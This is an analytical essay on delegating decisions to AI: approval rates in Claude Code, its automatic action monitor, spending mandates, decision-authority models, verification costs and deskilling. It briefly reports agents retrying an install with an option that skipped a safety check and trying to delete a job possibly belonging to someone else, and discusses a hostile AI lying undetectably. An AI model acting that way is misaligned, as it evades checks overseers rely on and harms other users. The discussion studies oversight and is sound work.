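Programmers who use AI agents now work with the same kinds of rules. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs on a user's computer, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People seem to use their judgment on plans and approve the execution with little thought.

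Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer who could lose a real database. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. Even so, a rule that sends every case to a person can give that person little real authority.

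In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. The agent can read files and edit those inside the user's project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user can review the edits. A second AI model decides whether to allow most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person.

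Before this change, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which appeared in February, examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

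Anthropic concluded that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence of close watching than they seem. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by saying no, while someone who has switched to automatic approval can only interrupt it. The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. In those cases the agent's own judgment serves the same purpose as the manager's 50-cent threshold.

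Anthropic also uses automatic checks on its own agents. In August 2026, a system that inspects actions before they run blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). That is still more than 21,000 blocked actions in a month. A separate system reviews work afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to a person.

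The low rate of blocking might mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the check misses a good deal. The rate also depends on whether one counts actions or sessions, since an agent may take hundreds of harmless actions in a session. Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses the automatic check in Claude Code, included at least one block.

### Spending mandates

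A shopping agent needs limits on spending as well as on actions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, sets them through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a buyer has authorised. *Agents of Commerce* gives the example of a buyer who wants a certain pair of running shoes as soon as they go on sale. The agent asks for a top price, a size and a colour, and the buyer authorises a mandate with those terms. The agent can then buy the shoes while the buyer is asleep. If something goes wrong, the payment processor can use the signed records to work out who is responsible.

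Few shoppers seem ready to delegate this much. According to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026), Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September 2026 that people were adopting AI to choose products but not yet to pay for them. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) likewise reports that consumers are hesitant to let agents spend their money, which in effect means they require human approval for purchases of any size.

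### Where rules run out

Nobody can list every case in advance. In October 2011, ten months before its major failure, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks had left test data in a live system. Knight restricted that system's hours, changed when it would stop quoting prices and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised these changes, none of which covered the router, for guarding only against "the exact problem at hand".

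Chin and colleagues explain the general difficulty using requisite variety, a term from cybernetics for having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of a goal. The pricing program has very little. If a supplier recalls contaminated chicken and customers hear about it, the right response is to take the curry off sale, but the program cannot do that. When sales collapse, it will cut the price to $7.20.

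A system can also follow a rule exactly and still defeat its purpose. The manager set the 10% band to keep prices fairly steady for customers. Suppose the program earns more by charging $8.80 at weekends and $7.20 on other days. Customers then see the curry go up by 22% on Saturday, although its price always stays within 10% of the base. She could forbid changes of more than 3% a night, but the price could still rise from the bottom of the band to the top in a week.

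Agents find such gaps without ill intent. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal records, an agent tried to install software and failed a safety check, so it tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer system, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though that job could have belonged to somebody else.

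Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compared this problem to that of incomplete contracts, which economists have studied for decades. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), they treated the goal a designer gives an AI system as a contract. Nearly all contracts are incomplete because the parties cannot foresee everything, writing down what they do foresee takes time and money, and some of what they care about is impossible to prove in court.

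Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that AI systems need some way to draw on implied terms, like those that customs and courts add to human contracts, because designers cannot write complete instructions. Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way and breaking it does not affect the reward, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around the vase, knowing that the employer would object.

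They also borrowed a result about incentives. If an employer can measure only part of a job, a strong reward for that part draws effort away from the rest, so a weaker reward may work better. Similarly, a pricing program designed too strongly around profit might lose customers' trust, because the day's sales figures don't measure it.

The comparison with workers offers limited reassurance. Workers fill gaps in the rules partly because they share their employer's sense of what matters and can lose their jobs if they ignore it. A machine might correctly predict that the manager would object to an action and still take it, unless its designers made it give weight to such objections.

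Anthropic's automatic check is meant to handle implied terms. It has more than twenty standard rules about what to block, but it must also judge whether the user's words authorised a particular action. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%, or about nine, though the rate is uncertain with so few cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes to a program, which did not give it permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier work.

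People wrote this system's rules, and they can add rules or switch the system off. But a machine now decides what the rules mean in cases those people never considered, so the fact that people wrote them supports the amplifier view less strongly here than it does for a price band.

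## When it pays to give a machine the final say

A firm that uses AI to help with a decision must choose whether the AI or a person has the final say. Giving it to whichever is right more often can be a mistake, as Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) showed in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. People look less hard for good options when a machine has the final say, and the firm can lose more from the options they miss than it gains from the machine's better choices. In the paper's model, a person always stays involved. In the bicycle paper, Agrawal and colleagues also ask when a machine should do a job alone, and they conclude that better tools make this less likely. Their conclusion depends heavily on an assumption about machine judgment that newer work rejects.

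### Two favourites and one decision

Suppose the grocery chain launches a new range of meals each season, and the owner must give the final choice to either the manager or an AI system. One possible range would be best for the owner, and another would suit the manager best, perhaps because it is easier to run. Some of the rest would do so badly that launching nothing is better than picking at random. At first nobody knows which range is which.

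The AI finds the owner's best option with probability E, and consulting it costs nothing. The manager finds out what the ranges are worth with probability e. This probability also stands for her effort, which is costly to her. If the chain launches the owner's favourite, the owner gains B and the manager gains βb. If it launches the manager's favourite, the manager gains b and the owner gains αB. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far each side's favourite suits the other. With an α of 0.9, the owner loses only a tenth of the possible profit when the manager gets her way. (This α has nothing to do with payoff judgment, which had the same letter in the bicycle model.)

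Whichever of the two has the final say uses its own finding if it has one, and otherwise follows the other's advice. If the manager decides, the owner can therefore expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB

and if the AI decides, the owner can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

For any given level of effort by the manager, the owner does better when the AI has the final say. Who has the final say matters only when the manager and the AI have each found an option, and then the AI picks the owner's favourite while the manager picks her own. So the owner's only reason to let the manager decide is that she will work harder if she has the final say.

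The model adapts Aghion and Tirole's, in which the boss has to do her own research. They predicted that bosses would keep decisions about activities they know very well, because a subordinate's initiative adds little there. A good enough AI puts an owner in the same position even for activities she knows nothing about.

### Why people try less hard

If the manager has the final say and finds her favourite range, she gets b. If she finds nothing, she falls back on the AI's suggestion, which is worth Eβb to her on average. Successful research therefore gains her (1 − Eβ)b on average. If the AI has the final say, her research matters only when the AI finds nothing, so success gains her (1 − E)b on average. This gain is smaller unless the owner's favourite suits her perfectly. Athey and colleagues describe the manager's weaker incentive to do research as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

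To put numbers on this, let B and b both equal 1 and let effort cost the manager e²/2. She then chooses an effort of 1 − Eβ if she decides and 1 − E if the AI does. With α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and an AI that finds the best range 30% of the time, the outcomes are:

| | Manager decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's effort | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Owner's payoff | 0.810 | 0.741 |

If the manager worked just as hard under the AI, the owner would get about 0.836. The AI's better choices raise the owner's payoff by about 0.026, but the manager's reduced effort lowers it by about 0.095.

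In this example the AI should decide only if E is above 0.875. Suppose it finds the best range 80% of the time. A manager with the final say would put in an effort of only 0.6, so she would find something less often than the AI does, and yet the owner would still be better off letting her decide, by 0.86 to 0.836. (The working paper gives a shortcut for this cost function, but it turns the ratio of the two effort levels upside down and would give the AI the decision in every case.)

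The threshold depends heavily on how well the manager's interests match the owner's. If α falls to 0.6 and nothing else changes, the AI should decide no matter how rarely it finds the best range.

Without any AI, the manager's effort in this example would be 1, so she would always find her favourite and the owner would get 0.9, more than in either column of the table. An AI would have to find the best range about 89% of the time to be worth having. But few managers are certain to find a good option alone. If b is only 0.5, because the choice matters less to her, her effort without AI is 0.5 and the owner gets 0.45. An adviser with an E of 0.3 then raises the owner's payoff to 0.555. That makes the AI well worth having, but the threshold for giving it the final say is still 0.875.

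### Four kinds of AI

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems by who should have the final say and by whether the organisation gains from making the AI better.

| | AI decides | Person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI helps | Replacement | Augmentation |
| Worse AI helps | Unreliable | Antagonistic |

Replacement AI finds the best option nearly every time, so it hardly matters if people stop looking. Augmentation AI advises people whose interests are close to the organisation's and whose effort barely falls as the advice improves. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives the example of a system that ranks loan applications but leaves the lending decision to an employee. The chain's AI is augmentation AI when b is 0.5. Raising E from 0.3 to 0.4 reduces the manager's effort slightly, from 0.425 to 0.4, but increases the owner's payoff from 0.555 to 0.6.

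With unreliable AI, the machine has the final say, but the organisation keeps the AI's quality below what is technically possible so that people keep contributing. This is hard to justify in the worked example, because as AI quality (E) rises, the owner's payoff either rises throughout or falls and then rises. She therefore does best with either the best AI available or none. A deliberately mediocre system would be the best choice only if people's effort responded differently to AI quality.

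With antagonistic AI, a person has the final say, and the AI recommends options she dislikes, which gives her a reason to find something better. Suppose that b is 0.5 and the chain's AI, when it finds anything, suggests a range worth 0.8 to the owner and 0.05 to the manager, instead of one worth 1 to the owner and 0.25 to the manager. The manager's effort rises from 0.425 to 0.485, and the owner's payoff rises from 0.555 to 0.560. Few firms would want to annoy their staff deliberately for such a small gain.

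Antagonism can also arise unintentionally. Miller describes hiring managers who prefer candidates who look like them. An unbiased AI would recommend other candidates, so these managers might read every application to argue for their favourites. Letting the AI overrule them would remove the bias from the decision, but also much of their motivation to read the applications.

Athey and colleagues deliberately left pay out of their model. A manager with a share of the profits would have a reason to keep looking for good ranges whoever made the final choice, so some firms could get that effort more cheaply by paying a bonus than by using a worse machine.

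### Does better advice make people lazy?

Dell'Acqua tested the idea in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés, some with recommendations from an algorithm. Recruiters were more likely to leave the work to the algorithm when its advice was very good. Experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI, but with the higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters.

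A larger and more recent experiment found the same tendency but supported a different conclusion. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people to judge whether statements were true or false. Some saw a probability from an AI fact-checker built on GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. They spent about 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48 and consulted outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%, but their accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.3%. The AI's information improved accuracy by much more than the reduced effort lowered it, so there was no reason to hide the information or make it worse.

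The experiment only partly tests the theory. The participants all wanted the correct answer, so there was no conflict like the one between the owner and the manager. The experiment also varied what people saw, whereas Athey and colleagues were mainly concerned with who decides.

The best arrangement let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and left the rest to people. It was right 74.9% of the time, about 1.6 percentage points more than the AI would have been alone. Showing people the AI's probabilities for their statements made almost no difference, because the AI was unsure about them. When the AI was confident, people relied on it too little, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found out themselves.

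The researchers then estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines her own information with an AI's. In the model, the best performer may be the person alone, the AI alone or the person with AI assistance, depending on how capable the AI is and how much its information overlaps with hers. For example, if the chain's manager and its AI both rely on the same faulty sales report, she may take their agreement as confirmation and so count the same mistake twice.

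Dividing cases by the AI's confidence also gives power to whoever sets the threshold. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, points out that thresholds and rules for passing on exceptions change people's decision rights in practice. If the chain lowers its AI's threshold for acting from 90% confidence to 80%, hundreds of decisions could pass from the manager to the AI without any change to her job description.

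### When a machine should work alone

The bicycle model compares a person using a tool with an automated system with no person in it. As before, a person with opportunity judgment γ who earns M from each improvement can expect γM / (1 − δγ) in total, where δ discounts later rounds.

An automated system, Agrawal and colleagues argue, has to work with judgment that people fixed in advance, and cannot adapt it when circumstances change. They call the resulting loss the flexibility gap. If a person would spot an opportunity with probability γ, the machine spots one with probability ργ, where ρ is above 0 and at most 1. Dividing the machine's total value by the person's shows that automation is the better choice when

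ρ × (1 − δγ)/(1 − δργ) × (M of the machine / M of the person) > 1.

The first ρ reflects the machine's lower chance of starting each round. The fraction after it reflects the shorter run of improvements that follows.

The better of the two managers in the earlier example has γ = 0.8 and δ = 0.95. A machine with ρ = 0.9 has a 72% chance of spotting an improvement. Her process is worth 3.33 times what she earns per step, while the machine's is worth 2.28 times what it earns. If both earn the same per step, the machine's 10% disadvantage in spotting opportunities becomes a 32% disadvantage in total value, so it must earn about 46% more per step to match her.

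The machine may also have weaker payoff judgment, which lowers what it earns per step. Suppose each improvement the manager attempts brings in $20,000 on average and costs $10,000 in effort, so she earns $10,000 per step. A machine that is just as likely to succeed, but has 90% of her payoff judgment, brings in $18,000. It must earn about $14,600 per step to be the better choice, so its running costs have to stay below roughly $3,400 per step.

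Agrawal and colleagues call this kind of penalty a formidable challenge for automation. Yet in this example, a machine that costs a few hundred dollars per step would easily be the better choice, even with weaker judgment of both kinds. Their comparison also leaves out scale. A machine can work around the clock, and many copies of it can run at once, while the manager can pursue only a limited number of ideas.

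### Do better tools delay automation?

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that better tools can make full automation less likely, which they call a paradox. A better tool increases what a person earns per step, so a machine working alone must earn more to justify replacing that person. Suppose the automated system earns $16,000 per step and the manager earns $10,000. The owner should automate, because the system earns 60% more than the manager and needs to earn only 46% more. If better software then raises the manager's earnings to $12,000, the system earns only a third more, and the owner should keep the manager.

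The paper cites research on older technologies showing that cash machines led to more people working in retail banking, and that AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching completely. Full automation came sooner in routine work that needed little judgment, such as detecting financial fraud. But AT&T did eventually automate all its switching, so its history is better evidence that automation can be slow than that it will remain incomplete.

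The argument depends on the tool improving while the automated system stays the same. That assumption is reasonable for design software, because a better drawing program still cannot decide what to draw. It is much less reasonable when the manager's tool is an AI system that could also run the meals business without her. If the same advance raises both her earnings and the machine's by 20%, the machine earns $19,200, again 60% more than she does.

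The advance might also improve the machine's judgment. The table shows how much the machine would have to earn per step for different values of ρ, with γ and δ as before.

| ρ | Machine's chance of spotting an improvement | Earnings per step needed to match a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 72% | 46% more |
| 0.95 | 76% | 22% more |
| 1.00 | 80% | the same |
| 1.05 | 84% | about 20% less |

The paper rules out the last row by definition. It treats even ρ = 1 as an ideal that machines will typically not reach, because a person can adapt to each case and a machine cannot. The algebra doesn't require this limit. If a machine spotted opportunities only 5% more often than the manager, automation would win even if the machine earned nearly 20% less per step, because a small machine advantage in judgment would multiply in the same way as a small human one. So the paradox depends on whether machine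 judgment stays below human judgment, a question about the abilities of AI systems that can't be settled within the model.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes the assumption. It predicts that AI agents that keep learning will acquire both opportunity judgment and payoff judgment, and it describes the flexibility gap as a "retreating technological frontier". In its model, machines take over a task once people can measure its results reliably, so a task that needs flexible expertise today may become routine machine work later. People's time to check what the machines do remains scarce.

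On this view, ρ differs between decisions and changes over time. The chain learns within a day how a new curry price affected sales, so a pricing system gets a lot of feedback. Learning whether prepared meals were a good business to enter might take five years, and even then nobody would know what would have happened otherwise. Machine judgment should catch up sooner on prices than on new lines of business, unless experience from many other companies can make up for the lack of feedback from this one.

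### An AI whose aims are unknown

An AI that judges well can still be a bad choice for the final say if it pursues the wrong aims. Athey and colleagues assume for most of their paper that the AI picks the best option for its owner whenever it finds that option. Fudenberg and Liang (2025) drop that assumption in *Friend or Foe* and study someone who must decide how much to let an AI influence medical treatment without knowing whether the AI is helpful or hostile.

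Suppose a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating one of them gains a point, treating anyone else loses a point, and leaving a patient untreated scores zero. The AI learns a trait that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and reports how the trait relates to whether the treatment works. In the best case, the treatment works for exactly the patients in the smaller group, and a helpful AI reports this. The average score is then 0.4. In the worst case, the treatment again works for exactly the smaller group, but a hostile AI reports that it works for nobody there and for two-thirds of the larger group. Doctors then treat the entire larger group, where it works for nobody, and the average score is −0.6.

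The lie is consistent with everything the doctors know, because two-thirds of 60% is 40%. Checking the AI against existing data would not reveal the lie. Treating nobody scores zero, so someone who considered only these two extremes would have to be more than 60% sure that the AI was helpful before using it.

Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the AI can separate out only 1% of them, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. It cannot convince the doctors to treat the other 99%, because they know that only 25% of patients need treatment. A nightly cap on the number of price cuts would protect the grocery chain in a similar way. But the cap also limits the good an AI can do.

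Such limits make it possible to use an AI that one only partly trusts. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes that people routinely delegate to others with different values, as patients do with doctors. But it finds that, even if both are perfectly rational, a person should delegate every possible decision to an AI only if she trusts its beliefs completely and its values match hers almost perfectly. By that standard, a sensible owner might let an AI decide on pricing, purchasing and recipes long before she had good reason to hand over everything.

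### Changing the machine's share over time

These models mostly give the final say entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) lets the AI's share of authority vary between 0 and 1 and adjusts it as evidence about the AI's quality arrives. The organisation takes a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and the result of an established procedure. If the AI proposes $7.20 for a curry, the established procedure gives $7.80 and the AI's share is a quarter, the price is $7.65. The share depends mainly on the AI's track record and the risks involved, so an AI cannot gain authority just by reporting more confidence.

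Dixon compared this adaptive method with five simpler rules in simulations. When the AI was consistently poor, the best rule was to pull its recommendations quickly back towards the established procedure. The adaptive method did best when the AI was fragile, improving or already good. But Dixon scored all the rules on the objective that the adaptive method was built to maximise, which gave that method an advantage.

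Averaging works for prices and investments, but not for a decision such as whether the chain should become a haulage business. For decisions that cannot be split, Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can reverse the decision afterwards at a cost. She will reverse it only if the mistake costs more than the reversal. This gives the subordinate more freedom than prior approval would, but less than an irrevocable right to decide.

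The same arrangement could suit an AI that sets prices, because the manager can restore an old price the next morning for almost nothing. It would be a poor way to supervise an AI that could sell the chain's kitchens, because by the time she noticed a mistaken sale, buying them back might cost more than the mistake itself.

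## Why checking becomes the scarce human task

A manager can restore an old price or cancel a bad sale only if she notices the machine's mistake, and noticing takes time. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that the time people have for checking will become the main limit on what an economy can gain from AI. More computing power keeps making machine work cheaper, but verification, which means checking that a machine's output or action is what somebody wanted, still needs experienced people. The argument explains well where AI is risky to use, but it is less convincing as a forecast because machines can do some kinds of checking too.

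### Two costs

In the model, the cost of automating a task rises with the task's complexity and falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. If computing power doubles, the cost halves. A firm gives the task to a machine once this cost drops below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it.

Checking follows a different formula:

cost of checking = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is the delay before events show whether the work was right, and S is the checker's experience. A programmer finds out in seconds whether a program runs, while an investor may wait ten years. Reading an investment plan might take only an afternoon, but Catalini and colleagues also count the years during which the reader remains answerable for it. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome. But experts also charge more, and if a checker with twice the experience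 charges two and a half times as much per hour, the check costs 25% more.

Since firms will pay only so much for a check, tasks fall into four zones, shown here with examples from the grocery chain.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: nightly prices | Runaway risk zone: a plan for a new line of business |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone: repairing a chiller | Pure tacit zone: winning a supplier's trust over years |

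The model offers a reason why chatbots and image generators caught on early: people can judge a picture or a short answer in seconds.

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that machines can do for less than a human wage, minus the share that people can afford to check. If machines can do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, the gap is 10 percentage points. This can badly understate the problem, because if only 30% of tasks are in both groups, machines can do another 30% that nobody can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues use the gap as a rough gauge of pressure and acknowledge that the size of this risk zone matters more.

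They expect firms to adopt a "sandwich" arrangement in which people state what they want, machines carry it out, and people check the results and take responsibility for them. This resembles Licklider's partnership, except that machines would make planning decisions as well as do routine work.

### When skipping the check pays

Suppose the chain's AI writes allergen labels for new meals. Each label costs $2 to produce and $30 for a food technologist to check against the suppliers' ingredient lists. A correct label is worth $40 to the chain, while a wrong one is worth nothing and does $400 of harm on average. If the check catches every mistake, it saves an average of $400 times the error rate per label. A chain that bears all the harm should pay for the check only when the error rate is above 30/400, or 7.5%.

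Now suppose the chain bears only half the harm, in refunds and wasted stock. The rest falls on customers who get ill and never connect it with the meal. Catching a mistake now saves the chain $200, so the check is worth its price only above an error rate of 15%. If the AI gets 10% of labels wrong, the average results per label are:

| | With the check | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the chain | $4 | $14 |
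| Gain to the chain and its customers together | $4 | −$6 |

The chain earns more by skipping the check, even though unchecked labels do more harm than good overall. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues call this one a "Trojan Horse" externality because faulty work looks like good work until something goes wrong. In their model, its size is the amount of AI work, times the share that nobody can reliably check, times how far the AI has drifted from what people want. If agents do 1,000 tasks, 40% go unchecked and a tenth of those serve the wrong end, the total is 40 tasks.

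Skipping a check is sometimes reasonable. At an error rate of 5%, a check costs $30 and saves only $20, even counting the harm to customers. At 10%, the chain would start checking if it had to bear more than three-quarters of the harm, or if better tools cut the cost of a check below $20. Catalini and colleagues recommend both approaches, through liability rules, compulsory insurance and investment in tools that make AI behaviour easier to inspect. They add that firms have too little reason to develop better checks, because the resulting tools and precedents also help their competitors. But liability only works on firms that recognise the risk. Knight Capital bore its own trading loss, yet it had not required a second person to check the installation.

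The amount of work also matters. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) separates producing a first version from judging whether it is fit for use, and models what happens when producing it takes little effort. Suppose the AI writes 100 labels a week. Software can fully check 20 of them, and the technologist has time to check 40 of the other 80, so 60% get checked. If the AI then writes 200 labels, software checks 40 and the technologist still checks 40, so the share checked drops to 40%. If software could fully check every label, the share would stay at 100% however many the AI wrote.

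Companies often pay for AI licences before they plan for this extra checking, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which compares the result to adding machines at the start of a production line without adding inspectors at the end. But checking capacity can grow. Gan found that reviews at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, have kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. Reviews have become shorter since 2022, though, and reviewers report less confidence in them. This suggests that the number of checks is a poor measure of how thoroughly work is checked, though it does not prove that AI caused the decline.

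### Where checkers come from

Catalini and colleagues expect experienced checkers to become scarcer just as firms need more of them. People learn to recognise bad work by doing routine work and getting some of it wrong, and machines are taking over much of that work. The researchers call the result the missing junior loop. In the simplest version of their model, experience grows with hours of practice and fades at a constant rate, so in the long run it is proportional to practice. If food technologists cut their hands-on work from half their time to a quarter, their experience eventually halves, and at the same pay the $30 check costs $60. Even a chain that bore all the harm would then check labels only if the error rate was above 15%.

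Practice on simulated cases could replace some of the lost work, and it is the main remedy in the model. The model leaves out what people learn from checking. This seems too strict, since editors and examiners learn a good deal from other people's mistakes.

Experts also pass their knowledge to the machines. Each time the technologist corrects a label, she creates an example that the next AI system can learn from. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. An expert gains little by withholding her corrections, because a competitor with similar knowledge can sell his. This threatens oversight less than the loss of training does, because the corrections should also make the AI more accurate, and more accurate work needs less checking.

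Some direct evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

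In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which 52 programmers completed tasks with a software library they did not know. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. This supports the claim that doing a task with AI teaches less than doing it by hand, though a short experiment can't show how much people would learn over years at work.

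### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* that AI has cut the subsidy for this hidden training. If he is right, a fall in junior hiring today means fewer people who can check machines later.

The best-known evidence of such a fall is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering millions of US workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The main cause was less hiring, not more departures,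 and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present this divergence as a measure of AI's effect. Some of it began before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. It is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. In public US employment records, Meng and Chen found that employment of young workers in exposed industries was about 16% lower than one would expect from older workers and other industries. They used the same method on the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, long before generative AI, and found relative losses of 15% to 18%. Those earlier periods differed somewhat, because older workers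 in these industries lost jobs too. A separate household survey gave a loss of 12% or only 2%, depending on the method. Meng and Chen also cite Danish research that found no early-career decline linked to employers' adoption of AI.

Studies of individual firms also have mixed results. Gan describes one in which junior employment at US firms recruiting staff to integrate generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms. In another study Gan describes, the apparent effect of AI on hiring mostly disappears after accounting for remote work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the early evidence on employment mixed, but cites British research in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring of juniors. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy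 and mismatched skills. It also reports that people with at least ten years' experience now send 30% of applications for entry-level jobs, so beginners may be losing jobs to experienced people as well as to machines.

A shortage of experts would take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 300 senior members, one in thirty retires each year, and ten people who entered a decade earlier replace them. If firms halve their intake of juniors today, the number of seniors stays at 300 for ten years, falls to about 257 over the next ten, and eventually settles at 150. Gan's model has this structure, and he describes its prediction of a later shortage as untested. The hiring data are consistent with the missing junior loop but cannot yet confirm it.

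### Checkers who defer to the machine

The fewer mistakes a checker finds, the higher the error rate must be before a check is worth paying for. If the food technologist catches every wrong label, a chain that bears all the harm should pay for her time only when the error rate is above 7.5%. If she catches 60% of them, that threshold rises to 12.5%.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it gives no warning, instead of looking at other evidence. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated flight. All of the students had instruments that showed what was happening, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid.

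Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, applied such findings to the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms, and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of human oversight helps governments justify using faulty algorithms and shifts the blame to the staff who operate them. Green wanted agencies to show why an algorithm was appropriate, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight would work, before the public or its representatives decided whether to approve it.

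Green wrote before AI agents were widely used, but newer tests support his demand for evidence. In one, most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, cites a synthesis of experiments in which people working with AI did not, on average, beat the better of the two working alone. A human check can therefore make a good system worse. People can also rely on AI too little, as they did in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment when the AI was confident.

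How closely people check also depends on how hard checking is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies in which people scrutinised AI output more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. The technologist would probably catch more errors if the AI placed each allergen next to the line in the supplier's list that mentions it. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), however, a worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which discourages close checking because a careful check may leave her with more work than a careless one.

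Hill is more concerned with problems that the final checker cannot see. Suppose an analyst writes that a new depot will pay for itself if fuel prices stay low. An AI system summarises the analysis accurately but briefly, a manager turns the summary into a slide, and the condition about fuel disappears. The owner then approves the depot. Nobody has made an obvious error, and even a careful reading of the slide would not reveal what is missing. Hill offers this as a theory and has not measured how often it happens, but the example shows why the owner needs access to the earlier work as well as the right to reject the result.

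### When machines can do the checking

Some work can be checked with almost no human judgment. Lean, a programming language and proof checker for mathematics, is one example. A person or an AI system writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and a small core program tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it.

Checking a long proof could once take years. Referees spent about four years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres, and were still only 99% certain it was right. Hales and his collaborators then worked until 2014 to put the proof into a form that two earlier proof checkers could confirm. Most of that effort went into the translation, and AI systems can now write formal proofs themselves. Somebody still has to read the theorem and its definitions, because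 Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, but a theorem with a ten-thousand-line proof may be only ten lines long.

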